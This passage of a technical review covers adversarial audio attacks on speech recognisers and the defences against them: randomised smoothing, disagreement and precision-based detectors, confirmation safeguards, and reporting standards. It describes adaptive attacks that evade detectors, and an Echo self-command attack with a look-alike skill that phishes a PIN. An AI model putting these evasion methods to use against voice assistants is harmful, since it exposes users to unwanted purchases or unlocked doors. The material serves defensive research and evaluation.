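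Prescott and colleagues then replaced the nearest entry, during the search only, with a weighted average of all the entries. If r is the vector to be compressed, entry eⱼ gets a weight proportional to exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖²/τ), and lowering τ gradually concentrates the weight on the nearest entry. The average has a useful gradient. The resulting attack did substantially more damage and largely removed the advantage of the compression settings that had looked best. The researchers did not tune it for each codec, so a determined attacker might do even more damage.

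### Random noise and voting

Randomised smoothing uses the defender's own noise. For a system that outputs a single label, such as a detector of spoken keywords, the defender makes many copies of the recording, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common label. A perturbation much fainter than this noise barely changes the range of noisy copies, so it can seldom change the vote. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no perturbation smaller than

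R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of its energy, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At p = 0.99, R is 2.33σ. (*Position* (2025) gives a more general formula that also uses the probability of the second most likely label.)

Voting on whole transcripts fails because there are too many possible transcripts. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) report that 100 noisy copies of an utterance typically produced 100 different transcripts. They therefore voted word by word, using a NIST program called ROVER that aligns the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. For example, "turn of the hall light", "turn off the whole light" and "turn off the hall night" are all different, but voting word by word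 gives "turn off the hall light".

They tested this on DeepSpeech2, a successor to DeepSpeech, after further training with noise. With 16 copies per utterance, clean WER was 9% with the weaker of two noise levels and 12% with the stronger, compared with 9.7% for the original model. Their attacks were adaptive and averaged the gradient over 16 noisy runs. The defence did not prevent these attacks, but it made them much louder. Untargeted attacks reached a WER of 100% at an SNR of about 25 dB without the defence and 10 to 15 dB with it. The SNR of successful targeted attacks fell from 27 dB to 14 dB with the weaker noise and 8 dB with the stronger.

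Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for transcripts. Suppose a single noisy run has a probability of at least p of producing a transcript with a WER below k, measured against some sentence s. That probability then stays above one half for any perturbation smaller than R. This guarantee is weaker than the one for labels in several ways. It covers a single noisy run, not the voted transcript, and estimating p with confidence takes thousands of runs of a large model. It also limits only the WER, so the meaning can still change. With k at 30%, the guarantee for "lock the front door" would allow "unlock the front door", which has a WER of 25%.

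The guarantee also covers only very faint perturbations. For most utterances, the weaker noise had an SNR of 10 to 14 dB. In a command of 20,000 samples, the noise has a total size of about σ√20,000, or 141σ. The guaranteed radius R at p = 0.99 is 2.33σ, which is 36 dB lower. If the noise has an SNR of 12 dB, the guarantee therefore covers only perturbations with an SNR of about 48 dB or higher. A perturbation at 48 dB has less than a hundredth of the energy of one at 27 dB.

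Recent work on easier tasks has the same limit. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 noisy copies of each clip to certify a keyword detector. With their strongest noise, about 92% of clips had the right label and some guarantee, but the median guarantee covered only perturbations at 66 dB or fainter. They also warn that adding noise to a spectrogram gives a guarantee about the spectrogram, which does not convert directly into one about the sound. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) certifies a spoken-dialogue model against perturbations up to about −26 dB, but the attacks in the study were louder, at −20 to 0 dB.

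### Detecting an attack

A detector rejects suspicious audio without changing the transcript. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) proposes transcribing the first part of a recording on its own and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript, using WER to measure the difference. Clean speech should give nearly the same words both times. A perturbation tuned to make the whole recording transcribe as "unlock the front door" may fail on the first half alone, which might come out as "turn off".

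Another method runs several recognisers and rejects audio on which they disagree strongly. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports an accuracy above 98% with one extra recogniser and 99.88% with more. To avoid detection, a targeted attacker has to make every recogniser output the same false text. An untargeted attack may also be detected if each recogniser garbles the speech differently. The recognisers should not share a public parent model, since perturbations transfer well between models with the same parent.

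*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan et al., 2026) gets a similar comparison from one model by running it in three number formats, one 32-bit and two 16-bit. The rounding differences hardly affect most clean transcripts but often disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. The paper compares detectors on targeted attacks by the probability that the detector rates an attacked recording as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 12 models, varying the precision scored 0.75 to 0.98 and comparing parts of a recording scored 0.81 to 0.96. DistriBlock, which measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each token, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Comparing parts failed completely on utterances of one or two words, which are common among voice commands.

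These scores apply to attackers who ignore the detector. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes an adaptive attack that includes several lengths of opening segment in its loss and gets past the comparison of parts with minimal extra perturbation. When Pizarro and colleagues adapted their own attacks, every one produced the chosen text. Combining detectors forced the attacker to use a louder perturbation. The SNR was 17 to 19 dB when evading the precision test alone, but −0.5 to 3.6 dB when evading the strongest combination, which makes the perturbation nearly as loud as the speech or louder. The extra noise helps only if somebody hears it. They averaged the SNR over short stretches, so these values are not directly comparable with the others here. The test covered 100 German recordings and one type of model.

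False alarms are another problem. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of clean commands. If one command in 10,000 is an attack, only about one rejection in 530 is correct. A detector that performs very well on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings could therefore be very annoying in everyday use.

### Safeguards outside the recogniser

A system can also limit the effects of a wrong transcript. These safeguards do not depend on how the attacker made the audio, but each covers only some attacks.

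| Safeguard | Can stop | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the command back and waiting for a spoken "yes" | A changed intent, if the user is listening | A loudspeaker that also plays "yes"; a look-alike application whose name sounds the same |
| Confirming on a phone or keypad | A command from any loudspeaker | A user who approves without reading |
| Checking the speaker's voice | A stranger's voice or ordinary synthetic speech | An altered recording of the owner; an attack on the voice check |

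Reading the name back aloud does not help with homophones. If Alexa opens "Sale" instead of "Sail", the user cannot hear the mistake, but a screen would show it.

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, showed why the confirmation should not use the same channel as the command. They made Amazon Echo speakers obey commands that the speakers themselves were playing from a Bluetooth device or a radio stream. Ordinary synthetic speech was enough to control smart appliances and buy items. Adversarial audio worked too rarely to be reliable. Some sensitive actions required a spoken PIN, but the attacker could open a malicious skill that imitated the assistant and asked the user for it. Typing the PIN into a phone app would avoid that particular attack. These findings may not describe current devices.

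*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) notes that the speaker-verification systems used in voice assistants and phone banking are also vulnerable to adversarial audio. In experiments by Dar and colleagues, recordings altered to produce short commands still matched the original speaker.

Asking for confirmation every time would make voice control tedious, so it makes sense to ask only before actions that could cause harm or are hard to undo, such as payments and unlocking doors. None of these safeguards helps when the transcript itself is the product, as with captions, searchable archives and content moderation, so those uses need a defence in the recogniser or its input.

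### What a robustness report should state

A WER measured under attack means little without the test conditions. The table lists the conditions a reader needs to know and shows how they apply to TransferBreaker.

| What to state | Why it matters | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean WER | The cost to ordinary users | 18.9%, against 16.4% with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Attacked WER | The damage that remains | 27.8%, against 92.6% |
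| Shares of substitutions, deletions and insertions | Whether words are wrong, missing or invented | A description of typical errors, but no shares |
| Intent success | Whether a device would do the wrong thing | No result, and no targeted attacks |
| SNR | How faint the perturbation is | At least 27 dB, with further tests from 17 to 37 dB |
| Attacker's access | Who could carry out the attack | The public model's parameters, with no queries to the private model |
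| Adaptation to the defence | Whether the result survives an informed attacker | 43.1% from a copy of the defence; 54.5% to 61.0% with full access |

By this standard, Nafez and colleagues report the attacker's side unusually well. They also tried stronger attacks, including one that combined six versions of the copied model and raised WER by only two or three points more. They give no error bars, because repeating the training was too expensive. The 65-point fall is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain the two-point lead over standard adversarial training against copied defences.

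The missing breakdown of errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions matters because the study describes Whisper's errors under attack as mostly insertions, yet its example, the short subtitle credit, need not contain any. For the defended models, a CER of 9.0% and a WER of 27.8% suggest that many wrong words were nearly right, so a reader could often correct them.

A voice assistant might not cope as well. If errors struck words independently, a command with three essential words would contain a harmful error 47% of the time at the clean WER of 18.9%, and 62% of the time at 27.8%. The true shares are probably lower because errors cluster and some are harmless, but measuring them would require testing whether the assistant identifies the user's intent correctly.
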